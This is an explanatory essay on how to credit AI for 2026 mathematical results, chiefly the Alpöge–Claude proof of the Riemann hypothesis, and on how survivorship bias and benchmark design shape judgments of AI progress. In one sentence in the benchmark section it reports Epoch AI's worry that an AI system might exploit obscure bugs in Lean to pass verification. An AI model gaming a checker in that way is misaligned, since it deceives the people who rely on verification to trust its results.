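The proof derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for number systems in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers, a problem that reduces to counting the points on a curve. He constructed a function that is zero many times over at each of these points, just as x³ is zero three times over at x = 0. A function of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero M times over at each point, there can be at most D/M points.

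A polynomial has a repeated zero at a point when its derivatives are zero there as well. A whole number such as 7 has no derivative, so anyone adapting Stepanov's argument to the original Riemann hypothesis needed a substitute for repeated zeros.

Alpöge wrote that he had planned to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simpler "toy" problem. He guided Claude to a situation that resembled the toy problem, where they examined chains of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries, and each lift in the chain does the job of one repeated zero. Claude suggested that, for a weighted count of the primes up to X, the chain should have about √X lifts, or a thousand if X is a million. In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge singled this out as the line that would make mathematicians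 "fall out of their chairs", and he added that there were tens of such moments.

It is less clear who thought of using a chain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with its length. Alpöge says the ideas in the toy problem "led us to examine" it, which could mean that either of them thought of it. His timeline also starts with a competitor's result, a "Stepanov determinant" that OpenAI announced on 6 October. It ends about six weeks later, on 16 November, with the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions.

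By the end, Claude was working beyond Alpöge's expertise. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", he wrote. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he acknowledged limited mastery of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. In a footnote, he warned that his description of Claude's parts came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense".

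This is a human + AI solution on any reading of the note. Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards it, and Claude supplied mathematics that he did not yet understand. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a report in which Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compared them to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". How much each contributed is uncertain because Alpöge is the only witness. He had a reason to praise Claude, since he works for the company that makes it and posted the note the day after that company's shares began trading. He also had a reason to emphasise his own part, since he had dreamed of solving the problem since his student days.

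### Seventeen million lines of Lean

The Lean code is 17 million lines long, probably more than people have ever written in the language, according to Understanding AI. Claude also produced a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but it was more than 250,000 pages long and Alpöge decided it was too unreadable to post.

The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib wrote in a joint statement on 21 November that they had "full confidence" in the proof, Hindustan Times reports. Andrew Sutherland of MIT reported that two independently written checking programs had accepted the code. By the end of the month, one team had compressed the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length, and found that it was still correct (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*).

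These checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they reveal little about who deserves credit for the proof. Kevin Buzzard, who helped verify it, said that mathematicians know the proof is correct without knowing what the proof is. James Maynard, a Fields medalist at Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much of the proof is new theory and how much combines existing techniques. Jonathan Keating, also at Oxford, thought at first glance that it used "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The compressed version may help people identify those ingredients.

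Some mathematicians objected to the way Alpöge released the result. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called it "garbled" and said Alpöge should have prepared a readable account first, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Terence Tao noted that there was at least a human author to consult. That is an advantage over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, although this author is still learning parts of the argument himself.

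### Masullo's unfinished proof

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft called *The Music of the Primes* appeared online. Its author, Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. He avoided AI partly because he worried that a model might reuse his ideas without crediting him. He was aiming for a wider result than Alpöge's, covering a family of functions that includes the Dirichlet L-functions.

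Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* gives the fullest account. Masullo started on the problem in the first year of his doctorate at Stanford. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months, and they planned to spend about another year on it. Alpöge's announcement changed their minds. Conrad feared that if they kept quiet, people would conclude that human creativity now depends on AI. Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the draft on his blog and asked other mathematicians to check it.

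About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the argument that they found with the help of AI models. He gave no details and took no position on whether the strategy was sound. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reported at the end of November that Masullo still had to address these problems.

Conrad has called the proof credible and without major gaps, but he is close to the project, and the draft is incomplete. Masullo derives a formula that connects the positions of the zeros with arithmetic data, and he wants to use it to show where the zeros must lie. On page 522, he has left only a note to state and prove the main theorems about those positions. The introduction sketches this step, but until he writes it out, nobody can check whether the formula leads to the Riemann hypothesis. Masullo said that the paper was "in no way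 in a state that is fit for submission or dissemination".

The draft is relevant to whether people would soon have proved the hypothesis without AI, but it can't change who proved it first.

### Five results under three rules

The table applies three rules to five results from 2026. The strict rule counts only autonomous solutions, in which all the mathematical ideas came from AI. The broad rule counts any solution in which AI was instrumental. The counterfactual rule counts a solution as AI's if people working without AI would probably not have found one within five years. Five years is arbitrary, but the rule needs some limit.

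| Result | Strict | Broad | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| M23 | No | Probably | Probably not |
| Hadamard 668 | Provisionally yes | Yes | Probably |
| Navier–Stokes | Yes, but disputed | Yes | Unclear |
| Riemann hypothesis | No | Yes | Probably |
| Total for AI | 3, of which 1 is secure | 4 or 5 | 3, and perhaps 4 |

The unit distance result is the clearest case for crediting AI. OpenAI's model produced the mathematics in one shot, and Epoch AI cites it as a significant autonomous contribution. It is less certain whether a person would have found the proof without AI. CMS Notes' *Collaboration With Our New Robot Overlords* describes the proof as very similar to something a person might have found. But nobody had found it in 80 years, perhaps because few people were looking for a counterexample.

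M23 fails the strict rule by its authors' own account. It probably passes the broad rule because AI helped to choose the computational strategy, although five experts might not agree that people needed AI to solve it. Before the problem was solved, Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* roughly guessed that an expert would need 3 to 12 months, and estimated that only 5 to 10 mathematicians had ever seriously tried. If the guess was right, the main obstacle was finding someone willing to spend the time. Four decades of failure suggest that the guess was too optimistic, but six specialists already interested in the problem might well have solved it within five years.

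For Hadamard 668, the strict entry follows Epoch AI's provisional label. The counterfactual is based on the slow pace of earlier work. Mathematicians settled size 268, then the smallest open case, in 1985, and size 428 in 2005. If each such advance takes about 20 years on average, the chance of one in any five-year period is a little over one in five. A human solution by 2031 therefore looks unlikely, though two cases are a weak basis for an average.

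The role of OpenAI's staff in the Navier–Stokes project was closer to managing a research team than to doing its mathematics, so the result counts as autonomous if OpenAI's account is right and Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work did not reach the agents. Experts expected someone to find a forced blow-up eventually, but it is hard to estimate how long that would have taken without AI, because Buckmaster and Alpöge were also using AI when they made rapid progress in 2026.

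The counterfactual for the Riemann hypothesis depends on Masullo, whose draft was the only sign that a human proof was near. In August, Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* described the problem as so unapproachable that most serious mathematicians would never attempt it. If Masullo repairs his proof within the next few years, the entry should change to "no", and AI would have solved the problem only shortly before a human did. People might still argue about whether his proof was fully human, since AI helped others find the mistakes.

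The strict and counterfactual rules credit AI with the same number of solutions, but not the same ones. They differ on Navier–Stokes, which counts under the strict rule and is left open under the counterfactual rule, and on the Riemann hypothesis, which counts only under the counterfactual rule. A longer time limit would reduce AI's total under the counterfactual rule, because people would have more time to solve each problem without AI.

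The date of AI's first solution depends much less on which rule is used, because the unit distance result is the earliest of the five and easily passes both the strict and broad rules. On a list of only the Millennium problems, however, the Navier–Stokes solution is the only one that passes the strict rule. If OpenAI's account of its independence turned out to be wrong, no Millennium problem would have an autonomous AI solution, even though AI was instrumental in solving two of them within three months.

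### The case for each rule

The best argument for a strict rule is that a broad one may soon credit AI with almost every solution. Mathematicians already use AI to search, code and check, as the M23 team did. If such help is enough, "AI solves an open problem" will come to mean little more than "someone solves an open problem". Requiring AI to be instrumental delays this, but the threshold will be harder to defend as the help becomes routine.

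People also care about what AI can do without an expert guiding it, and a strict rule measures this. Alpöge had prepared for the Riemann hypothesis for years, and very few people could have guided Claude as he did. But if a model can solve problems on its own, anyone with enough money can run it on hundreds of them.

Researchers can sometimes test autonomy directly. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes a problem that Barreto and Price had solved by prompting GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI then gave the problem to several models in its own test setup, and three of them solved it at least some of the time. That is much better evidence than anyone's recollection of who had which idea. Nobody can repeat the Riemann proof in this way without Alpöge's prompts, and even with them it might be very expensive.

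But if there are only two categories, a strict rule counts anything AI did not do alone as a human solution. Epoch AI's old policy would have recorded the Riemann hypothesis as solved by humans, although the human involved could not follow parts of the proof. That would be very misleading in a race between AI and people. Epoch AI changed its policy to capture cases like this, and a broad rule describes them better.

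A broad rule also avoids some arguments about who contributed each idea. Johannes Schmitt, a Swiss mathematician, tried to settle this by labelling every paragraph of a paper as written by a human or by AI, with links to the prompts and transcripts. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* praises the transparency but notes that labelling takes time and that the line between human and AI work is still unclear, since a person may have written the prompt or selected the output. The transcripts are probably more useful than the labels, because they let readers judge the division of work themselves.

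The LEAP version of a broad rule is hard to apply because its five experts have to understand the AI's part of a solution before they can decide whether it is original. They can't yet do this for the Riemann hypothesis. Lean confirmed the proof within a day, but mathematicians may need months or years to work out which of its ideas are new.

If the question is whether AI or a human will solve a problem first, Epoch AI's advice to count mixed solutions as AI's is sensible, because the alternative credits people with work they could not have done alone. If the question is what AI can do by itself, only autonomous solutions should count. Under these rules, the Riemann hypothesis settles the first question in AI's favour and leaves the second open.

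## What goes wrong if only the hardest problems are chosen?

The Riemann hypothesis became the most famous open problem in mathematics partly by staying open for 167 years. A problem solved within a decade drops off every list of great unsolved problems, however hard it looked at first. Lists of old problems therefore have survivorship bias, because they include only problems that earlier attempts failed to solve. They are a poor guide to how fast people solve problems, and they can lead readers to overestimate or underestimate AI.

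### How a list loses its easier problems

Suppose mathematicians pose 100 problems in the same year. Each problem has a hazard rate, the chance per year that someone will solve it if it is still open. The human hazard rate is 10% for 50 of the problems and 0.5% for the other 50. The average is 5.25%, so people solve about five problems in the first year, nearly all from the easier half.

If an easier problem has a 10% chance of being solved each year and a harder one has a 0.5% chance, the easier one has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of still being open after ten years, and the harder one about 95% (0.995^10). Harder problems therefore make up a growing share of those still open, and the average yearly chance of a solution falls.

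| Years | Easier problems still open | Harder problems still open | Total | Average hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 5.25% |
| 10 | 17.4 | 47.6 | 65.0 | 3.0% |
| 20 | 6.1 | 45.2 | 51.3 | 1.6% |
| 50 | 0.3 | 38.9 | 39.2 | 0.6% |

After 50 years, 99% of the problems still open come from the harder half. The average solution rate per open problem has fallen by a factor of nine, even though the problems are no harder and mathematicians are no worse. Someone who starts counting then will see a solution about once every four and a half years. They may conclude that people are hopeless at solving such problems, although people have solved 61 of the original 100.

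Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, described the same effect in an interview with Epoch AI. He said that interest and difficulty are different properties, but they go together because people try the interesting problems, so the interesting ones still unsolved "happen to be hard". According to Quanta Magazine, Thomas Bloom hoped his Erdős website would bring this about, with modern techniques clearing away the obscure problems and leaving a core of interesting, difficult ones.

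Real hazard rates also change over time, unlike those in the example. Litt started thinking about one problem in 2016 and solved it in 2024, using a result that didn't exist until 2023. A problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for 50 years may therefore be much closer to a solution than its record suggests.

### Does AI find the same problems hard?

Suppose AI has a 5.25% chance per year of solving any of the 100 problems, whichever half it comes from. On the original list, people solve problems at the same rate, so AI and people are equally likely to solve the next one. On the 39 survivors, AI still solves 5.25% a year but people solve only 0.56%, so AI solves the next one about 90% of the time. A race on the surviving list would badly understate people's ability, because fifty years of human work has removed the problems people are good at, and the list has not been filtered in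 the same way for AI.

Now suppose AI finds the same problems hard as people do. Successive models go from solving none of the easier half to solving all of it, but they still can't solve any of the harder half. On the original list, AI's score rises from 0 to 50. On the 39 survivors, it rises from 0 to about 0.3 of a problem. Anyone watching only the survivors would think AI had made no progress until it began to solve problems that people had failed to solve for 50 years.

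There is evidence for both cases. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, studied 3,840 AI attempts at 50 puzzles from a website where people solve mathematical problems by programming. They measured a puzzle's difficulty for people by averaging the five fastest human times. AI's chance of success fell as that time rose, roughly halving with each additional 4 hours for GPT-5.4, the strongest model they tested. On this set, the puzzles that were harder for people were largely harder for AI too.

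The amount of text AI generated per correct answer rose more slowly than the time people needed. For GPT-5.4, a puzzle that takes people ten times as long requires only about 4.4 times as much text per correct answer. This goes against Timothy Gowers's suggestion, which Holmes and Schmitt set out to test, that machines would fall further behind as problems got harder. But the calculation includes only puzzles that the model solved at least half the time, so it doesn't show what happens on puzzles it usually fails to solve.

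If the success curve continued beyond the data, GPT-5.4 would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem that takes a strong solver 40 hours. Yet an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture after people had failed to resolve it for 80 years. That was a different, unreleased model, but greater ability probably doesn't fully explain its success. Most people had been trying to prove the conjecture, so the time they had spent was a poor measure of how hard it was to disprove.

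Bloom explains this more fully in his remarks with Alon and colleagues. To find the counterexample, a good mathematician had to spend serious time on the conjecture and try to disprove it. They also had to think Erdős's construction was worth extending to other number systems, and know enough class field theory, a branch of algebraic number theory, to finish the argument. The model met all four conditions. If one mathematician in ten met each of them, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four.

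Two other Erdős problems follow this pattern. Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 at 18, concerns sets of numbers such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two selections have the same total. He conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Problem 74 is about colouring infinite graphs, and Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a certain strange graph existed. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved both conjectures. The model disproved Problem 1, probably the oldest open Erdős problem, in two of four attempts. It settled Problem 74 in all six attempts, once for only $47, with an argument that they describe as elementary.

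People can also share a habit unrelated to their beliefs. Problem 1196 is about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Nature reports that people who had tried it began by translating it into probability, while a GPT model solved it in its original form. In August, Schneier (2026) generalised from cases like these in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*. He sorted AI's advances into counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove and uses of known techniques that experts had not applied to the problem. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis may not fit either category.

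*Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) argues that such gaps arise because mathematicians combine the tools they have until they reach a problem that human minds can't handle, then either invent a new way of writing it down or leave it open for decades. If so, a list of old open problems partly reflects the limits of human memory and attention, which AI doesn't share.

To compare difficulty for people and for AI, Gowers has proposed measuring a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. "Look for a counterexample" is a very short hint, since the only alternative is "look for a proof", but Gowers never thought to try it when he worked a little on the unit distance problem. He thinks the full set of hints for that problem is fairly short. He guesses that an earlier human proof, of Erdős's related conjecture about how many different distances n points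 must determine, would need a much longer set. AI would then have an advantage on problems that need a few surprising hints, because it can draw on the whole literature and spend time on unlikely ideas.

In May, Gowers bet that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked. The Riemann hypothesis is an obvious candidate, but nobody can count the hints in a proof until someone understands it.

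People and AI still find many of the same problems hard. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty, and 51 were still open on 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). AI clearly does worse on these than on Bloom's other problems, which we wouldn't expect if difficulty for people were unrelated to difficulty for AI. So a list of old problems probably hid much of AI's early progress and now makes people look slower than they are, especially on problems where they spent decades trying to prove a statement that was false.

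### Six problems are too few

A test has a floor effect when everyone below a certain level gets the same score of zero. The Millennium Prize Problems have a very high floor. Holmes and Schmitt estimated that the longest puzzles the best model could solve half the time would take a human about 5 minutes in March 2025 and more than 4 hours in March 2026. Over the same year, AI's score on the six open Millennium problems stayed at zero.

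Part of the trouble is that the Millennium list has only six unsolved problems. If AI has a chance p of solving each problem, independently of the others, it fails on all six with probability (1 − p)^6. This falls below 5% only when p is above 39%. At 95% confidence, then, six failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 39%, which would be astonishing for problems of this kind. A longer list gives a much tighter limit. Four of the five models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested on Bloom's conjectures failed on all 68, and the same calculation puts the upper limit on their success rate there at 4.3%.

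Even a few successes leave AI's true success rate very uncertain. If Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis both count as AI successes, its score on the six problems rose from 0% to 33% in under three months. By the same kind of calculation, two successes out of six are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 73%. Even that range assumes the six problems are a random sample of some larger group, but the Clay Mathematics Institute picked them for their importance.

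### Longer lists and shared causes

Adding problems narrows the range, but it also makes at least one success much more likely, even if AI gets no better at solving them. If AI has an independent 2% chance of solving each problem, the chance that it solves at least one of n problems is 1 − 0.98^n. That is 11% for six problems and 93% for the 129 conjectures in Manifold's question about Wikipedia's list.

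But the 93% is too high if the chances aren't independent, and they can't be when one model attempts every problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that next year's model has a new ability that gives it a 20% chance of solving each problem, and a 90% chance that it doesn't and solves nothing. The average chance per problem is still 2%, and the expected number of solutions from 129 problems is still about 2.6. But the chance of at least one solution is now only 10%, compared with 7% for a list of six, so most of the advantage of a long list disappears. If the model does have the ability, it would be expected to solve about 26 of the 129 problems.

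Litt suggests thinking of a model as a single mathematician who is quite good at some problems and quite bad at others. In his Epoch AI interview, he pointed out that there were only a few strong models and that they tended to solve the same problems. Thousands of human mathematicians, with different training and tastes, fail in much more varied ways. If all of them have failed to solve a problem, that is better evidence that the problem is hard than a thousand failures by copies of one model.

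Repeated attempts show that whether GPT-6 Astra succeeds depends mostly on the problem. Besides its successes on Problems 1 and 74, it proved one conjecture in all four attempts and two others in one of three attempts each. Another 172 attempts by Adamczewski and Bloom, on 56 of the remaining conjectures, all failed. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and the model's six successes in six attempts at Problem 74 would be almost impossible. Running it again on the same list is therefore little help in predicting how it would do on a different one.

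Problems can also depend on each other. Seven of Bloom's 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 5 and 7, in which every pair has a different sum. He thinks a single insight could conceivably settle all seven, though that would surprise him. Another three entries come from one problem, which asks for the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, if there is a definite answer at all, and the benchmark has an entry for each, so proving one would settle all three.

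Counting the Sidon conjectures as one problem and the colouring entries as another reduces 68 to 60, which raises the limit after a score of zero only from 4.3% to 4.9%. It matters much more that the same model abilities can solve several problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had solved five of the 68 conjectures across all its attempts at the start of September. By 29 October the total was 17, and OpenAI's release that month had solved many of them at once. Forecasters should expect more long periods without a solution, followed by several solutions together.

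### Problems that nobody tried

Choosing easier or less famous problems might avoid survivor bias, but a low hazard rate doesn't always mean that a problem is difficult. The rate is roughly the number of serious attempts per year multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. A famous problem with ten attempts a year, each with a 0.05% chance of success, has a hazard rate of about 0.5%. So does a forgotten problem that someone tries once a century with a 50% chance of success. In the example of 100 problems, both would be in the "harder" half and would probably still be open after 50 years.

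Litt thinks that nearly all problems get too little attention because mathematicians specialise so narrowly. He told Epoch AI that for many problems, perhaps ten people know what the words in the statement mean. For some constructions, the best known example came from a simple search someone ran on a laptop over a weekend. He also predicted that the M23 problem would be solved if enough people worked on it, and the six mathematicians who tried in 2026 soon succeeded.

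The clearest evidence comes from Google DeepMind's test of an AI system on 700 Erdős problems. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that the system offered 212 possible solutions. Of the 200 that the team could definitely mark as right or wrong, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. They count five of the 13 as new, one more than Quanta Magazine's later figure. None of the five would have justified a research paper on its own, and some were about as hard as an exercise for graduate students.

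Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems were open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". A passing remark in a 1981 paper had answered one of them, though its authors apparently didn't realise they had solved an Erdős problem. Another was a variant of a question from a 2012 contest to select China's Olympiad team. The team thought the right expert could easily have answered any of the 13.

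A list of neglected problems therefore also understates human ability. People may not have used up their best ideas on these problems, as they have on famous old ones, because they may not have had any ideas about them yet. AI solves them first mainly because nobody else is working on them. Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine that models are "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit", a job that people find tedious and thankless. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports his warning that Erdős problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude". The same caution applies to *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of 492 conjectures about number sequences, most of which have probably received little attention.

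Solving neglected problems is useful, and a machine that does it cheaply could help mathematics a great deal. But these solutions aren't good evidence that AI can solve problems that people can't.

Neglect probably explains less about why famous problems remain open. Litt says that very few well-known conjectures have turned out to have short proofs, which suggests that people don't often overlook an easy solution to a problem they care about. But a famous problem may attract fewer serious attempts than its reputation implies. Experts can find it embarrassing to work on something like the Collatz conjecture, a simple puzzle about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers, because it also attracts many cranks. Litt says that mathematicians often think it would be nice to solve a famous problem but then don't try anything. A problem's age doesn't prove much either. Litt and a colleague solved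 a 40-year-old problem but did not publish it in the *Annals of Mathematics* because, once they had the solution, it wasn't that interesting.

### Problems that people named in advance

Despite their faults, famous problems have a great advantage because everyone knew, before AI could solve them, that a solution would count. A company that announces a solution to an unfamiliar problem may have tried hundreds of others. Tao (2026) complains in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that companies announce their successes but not their failures.

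Asking mathematicians beforehand which problems they think are hard stops them from changing their minds about difficulty after AI solves one. Litt, who recommends this, told Epoch AI that a solution by AI is partly evidence that AI is capable and partly evidence that the problem was easy, and that mathematicians are tempted to explain it entirely by the problem being easy.

Bloom had done this almost by accident when he posted a list of his top ten Erdős problems on 16 April 2026. He posted it because AI's early successes had led some people to think all Erdős problems were trivial. The list included the unit distance conjecture, and OpenAI announced a counterexample to it 34 days later. In his remarks with Alon and colleagues, Bloom says he had expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within a month.

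Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, made the strongest claim of this kind after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In a post that Zvi quotes, he called it "the singular math result that had been named, in advance" as a warning sign. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which isn't weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce material that is. Zvi adds that after earlier successes, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easier for it. But the Riemann hypothesis was the problem that people had named most often.

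If AI has an independent 2% chance of solving each problem on a list of 129, it will very likely solve at least one, even though its chance of solving a particular problem chosen beforehand is still 2%. People can always find a reason afterwards why the solved problem was important.

It is harder to establish whether people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky certainly had, since in December 2024 he asked his readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved it. Understanding AI also cites Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI told to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into a giant computer. But Bostrom was warning about the danger of giving an AI a badly chosen goal, not proposing a test of its ability. isinlor's question on Metaculus would have accepted any Millennium problem. "Singular" is therefore too strong, although no other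 problem has a better claim to it.

Naming a problem in advance also makes failures easier to see. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that a research version of Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed, though it improved a known lower bound on the fraction of zeros that satisfy it. But nobody outside the companies knows how many other attempts there were. By October, Tao suspected that AI companies were trying everything they had on the problem, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Naming a single problem prevents a company from substituting an easier one, but the company can still keep trying until it succeeds.

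One problem also cannot show how often AI succeeds. If AI solves the only problem it is tested on, its true success rate could still be as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. The proof is excellent evidence that AI can help solve a problem this hard, but it gives very little indication of whether AI can help solve the next one.

Yudkowsky expects the same methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Understanding AI replies that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The two positions are closer than they seem, because nobody can test a wedding plan as definitely as Lean checks a proof. The main disagreement is about AI research, where some results are easy to measure but others, such as whether an idea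 will still work on a much larger model, are slow and expensive to check.

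## How do benchmarks of unsolved problems choose their problems?

An ordinary mathematics benchmark comes with an answer key, so a program can mark a model's work in seconds, but open problems have no such key. If five models each made four attempts at each of 50 problems, mathematicians marking the work themselves would have 1,000 proofs to read, most of them wrong. A list that is longer than the Millennium problems and fixed before the attempts begin therefore needs problems whose solutions a computer can check.

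A benchmark can check solutions with a verifier written for each problem. This works only when a solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a matrix or a polynomial. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) calls this a generator–verifier gap. The other way is to state a conjecture in Lean and ask the model for a Lean proof. This allows many more problems, but the model has to write code as well as do mathematics.

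Of five results from 2026, a verifier that checks a constructed object could have confirmed only two. Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is quick to check because it consists of three polynomials and two points that they map to the same place. The Hadamard matrix of order 668 is just as easy to check. But the unit distance disproof concerns infinitely many arrangements of points, so checking any one of them would not establish the result. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof needs a long argument to show that its flow blows up, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November contains no object to check. Lean has accepted all three proofs.

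### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI took the first route with FrontierMath: Open Problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* dates the first announcement to 27 January 2026, and the list had grown to 50 problems by 31 July. Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board made up of Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik decided which were notable enough. Each problem belongs to one of four tiers, which Epoch AI defines roughly as follows:

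- Moderately Interesting: someone posed the problem at least 10 years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It has connections to broader questions, but no large research programme treats it as a priority.
- Solid Result: strong specialists would be pleased if their typical paper solved something this good. Few people outside the subfield would pay much attention.
- Major Advance: the median person in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and would probably make time to understand at least an outline of the solution.
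- Breakthrough: the median mathematician in any area would want to know about it, and it might be one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

These definitions mostly describe how mathematicians would react to a solution. Difficulty counts only indirectly, because Epoch AI wants every problem to be one that people have tried and failed to solve. When two tiers seemed plausible, Epoch AI chose the lower one to avoid downgrading a problem after someone had solved it.

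Some of the verifiers only substitute whole numbers into an equation, while others rely on specialised mathematical software. A verifier may also accept strong evidence in place of a proof. Epoch AI gives the example of a program that can factor certain large numbers faster than any known method could. Such a program would almost certainly use a new idea, although a few successes wouldn't prove that it works for every number.

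The list leans towards combinatorics and number theory, and towards problems that ask for a construction. Epoch AI concedes that AI may be especially good at such problems. This is plausible because a model looking for a matrix can test thousands of candidates by itself before it submits one, but it has no comparable way to test half of a proof. Progress on this list could therefore be much faster than progress in the rest of mathematics.

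Epoch AI decided against using Lean, partly because some of the problems are hard to state in Lean and partly because it wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from skill at writing formal proofs. It also worried that an AI system might exploit obscure bugs in Lean.

In its own tests, Epoch AI runs each model four times on every problem, with a limit of one million output tokens (words or parts of words) per run. The models can write Python, use a command line and search the web. Epoch AI publishes no percentage scores, because solved problems leave the list and the meaning of a score would keep changing. It also sells access to the verifiers, which are otherwise private, and names OpenAI as the only buyer so far. The verifiers don't contain the answers, since nobody has them, but a company with access can check as many attempts as it likes without anyone else knowing how many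 there were.

### Problems that may have no solution

A verifier can confirm that an object has the right properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. If a problem requires an object that doesn't exist, every model will fail. The object may also exist but be too large for any computer to check. Epoch AI combined very rough guesses about each problem and estimated that at least 10% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. It hopes the share is below 40%.

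If between 5 and 20 problems on a list of 50 are impossible for anyone to solve, a model that solved 10 would have solved 20% of the list, but between 22% and 33% of the solvable problems.

Epoch AI left out problems that ask for something mathematicians agree doesn't exist, such as a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. It kept problems on which opinion is divided, including one that amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a major open question in topology. If someone proves that conjecture, the verifier can't detect it, so Epoch AI will have to update the list by hand once mathematicians accept the proof.

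This also limits what we can conclude from a long run of failures. If a model fails on a Hadamard problem for two years, it may be weak at constructing matrices, or the matrix it is looking for may not exist.

The organisers of another project, First Proof, avoided the difficulty by using problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not published. Every problem therefore has a solution, and it is known how hard it is. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round, referees from a pool of thirty experts gave at least one passing grade for 7 of the 10 problems. However, these problems aren't open, and the referees have to repeat the marking for every new system.

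### The first AI solution, and why it disappeared from the list

In March 2026 Epoch AI announced the first AI solution to a problem on its list. Will Brian had contributed the problem, a conjecture from a 2019 paper by him and Paul Larson. It is a Ramsey-style problem, about patterns that become unavoidable in large structures, in this case hypergraphs, which are networks where a single link can join more than two points. Brian and Larson had failed to prove it in 2019 and in several attempts since. Barreto and Price obtained a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and Geby Jaff obtained another shortly afterwards. Epoch AI reported that Brian planned to write up the result for publication, possibly with further work prompted by the AI's ideas. He had expected from the start that a solution would be publishable in a standard specialist journal.

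On 31 July Epoch AI removed the problem, having decided in hindsight that it fell below the minimum standard of notability. This is hard to dispute, since the conjecture was seven years old and problems in the lowest tier are supposed to be at least ten. But Epoch AI could have seen this when it accepted the problem.

It was also the second such case. On 5 March, Epoch AI had removed another problem because a solution to it would not be publishable in its own right, but kept the problem's page online as a record of an AI-generated solution and the response to it. The first two AI solutions are therefore to problems no longer on the list. Epoch AI has removed at least three other problems because it lost confidence in what their verifiers could detect.

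Removing a minor problem is reasonable, but it can bias the results because people look hardest at a problem just after someone has solved it. Suppose a list has 20 problems, ten of them too minor to belong, and AI solves two of the minor ones and two of the others. If the editors reconsider only the solved problems, they remove the two minor ones, and AI's record falls from 4 out of 20 (20%) to 2 out of 18 (11%). If they reconsider the whole list, they remove all ten minor problems, and AI's record is 2 out of 10, which is still 20%.

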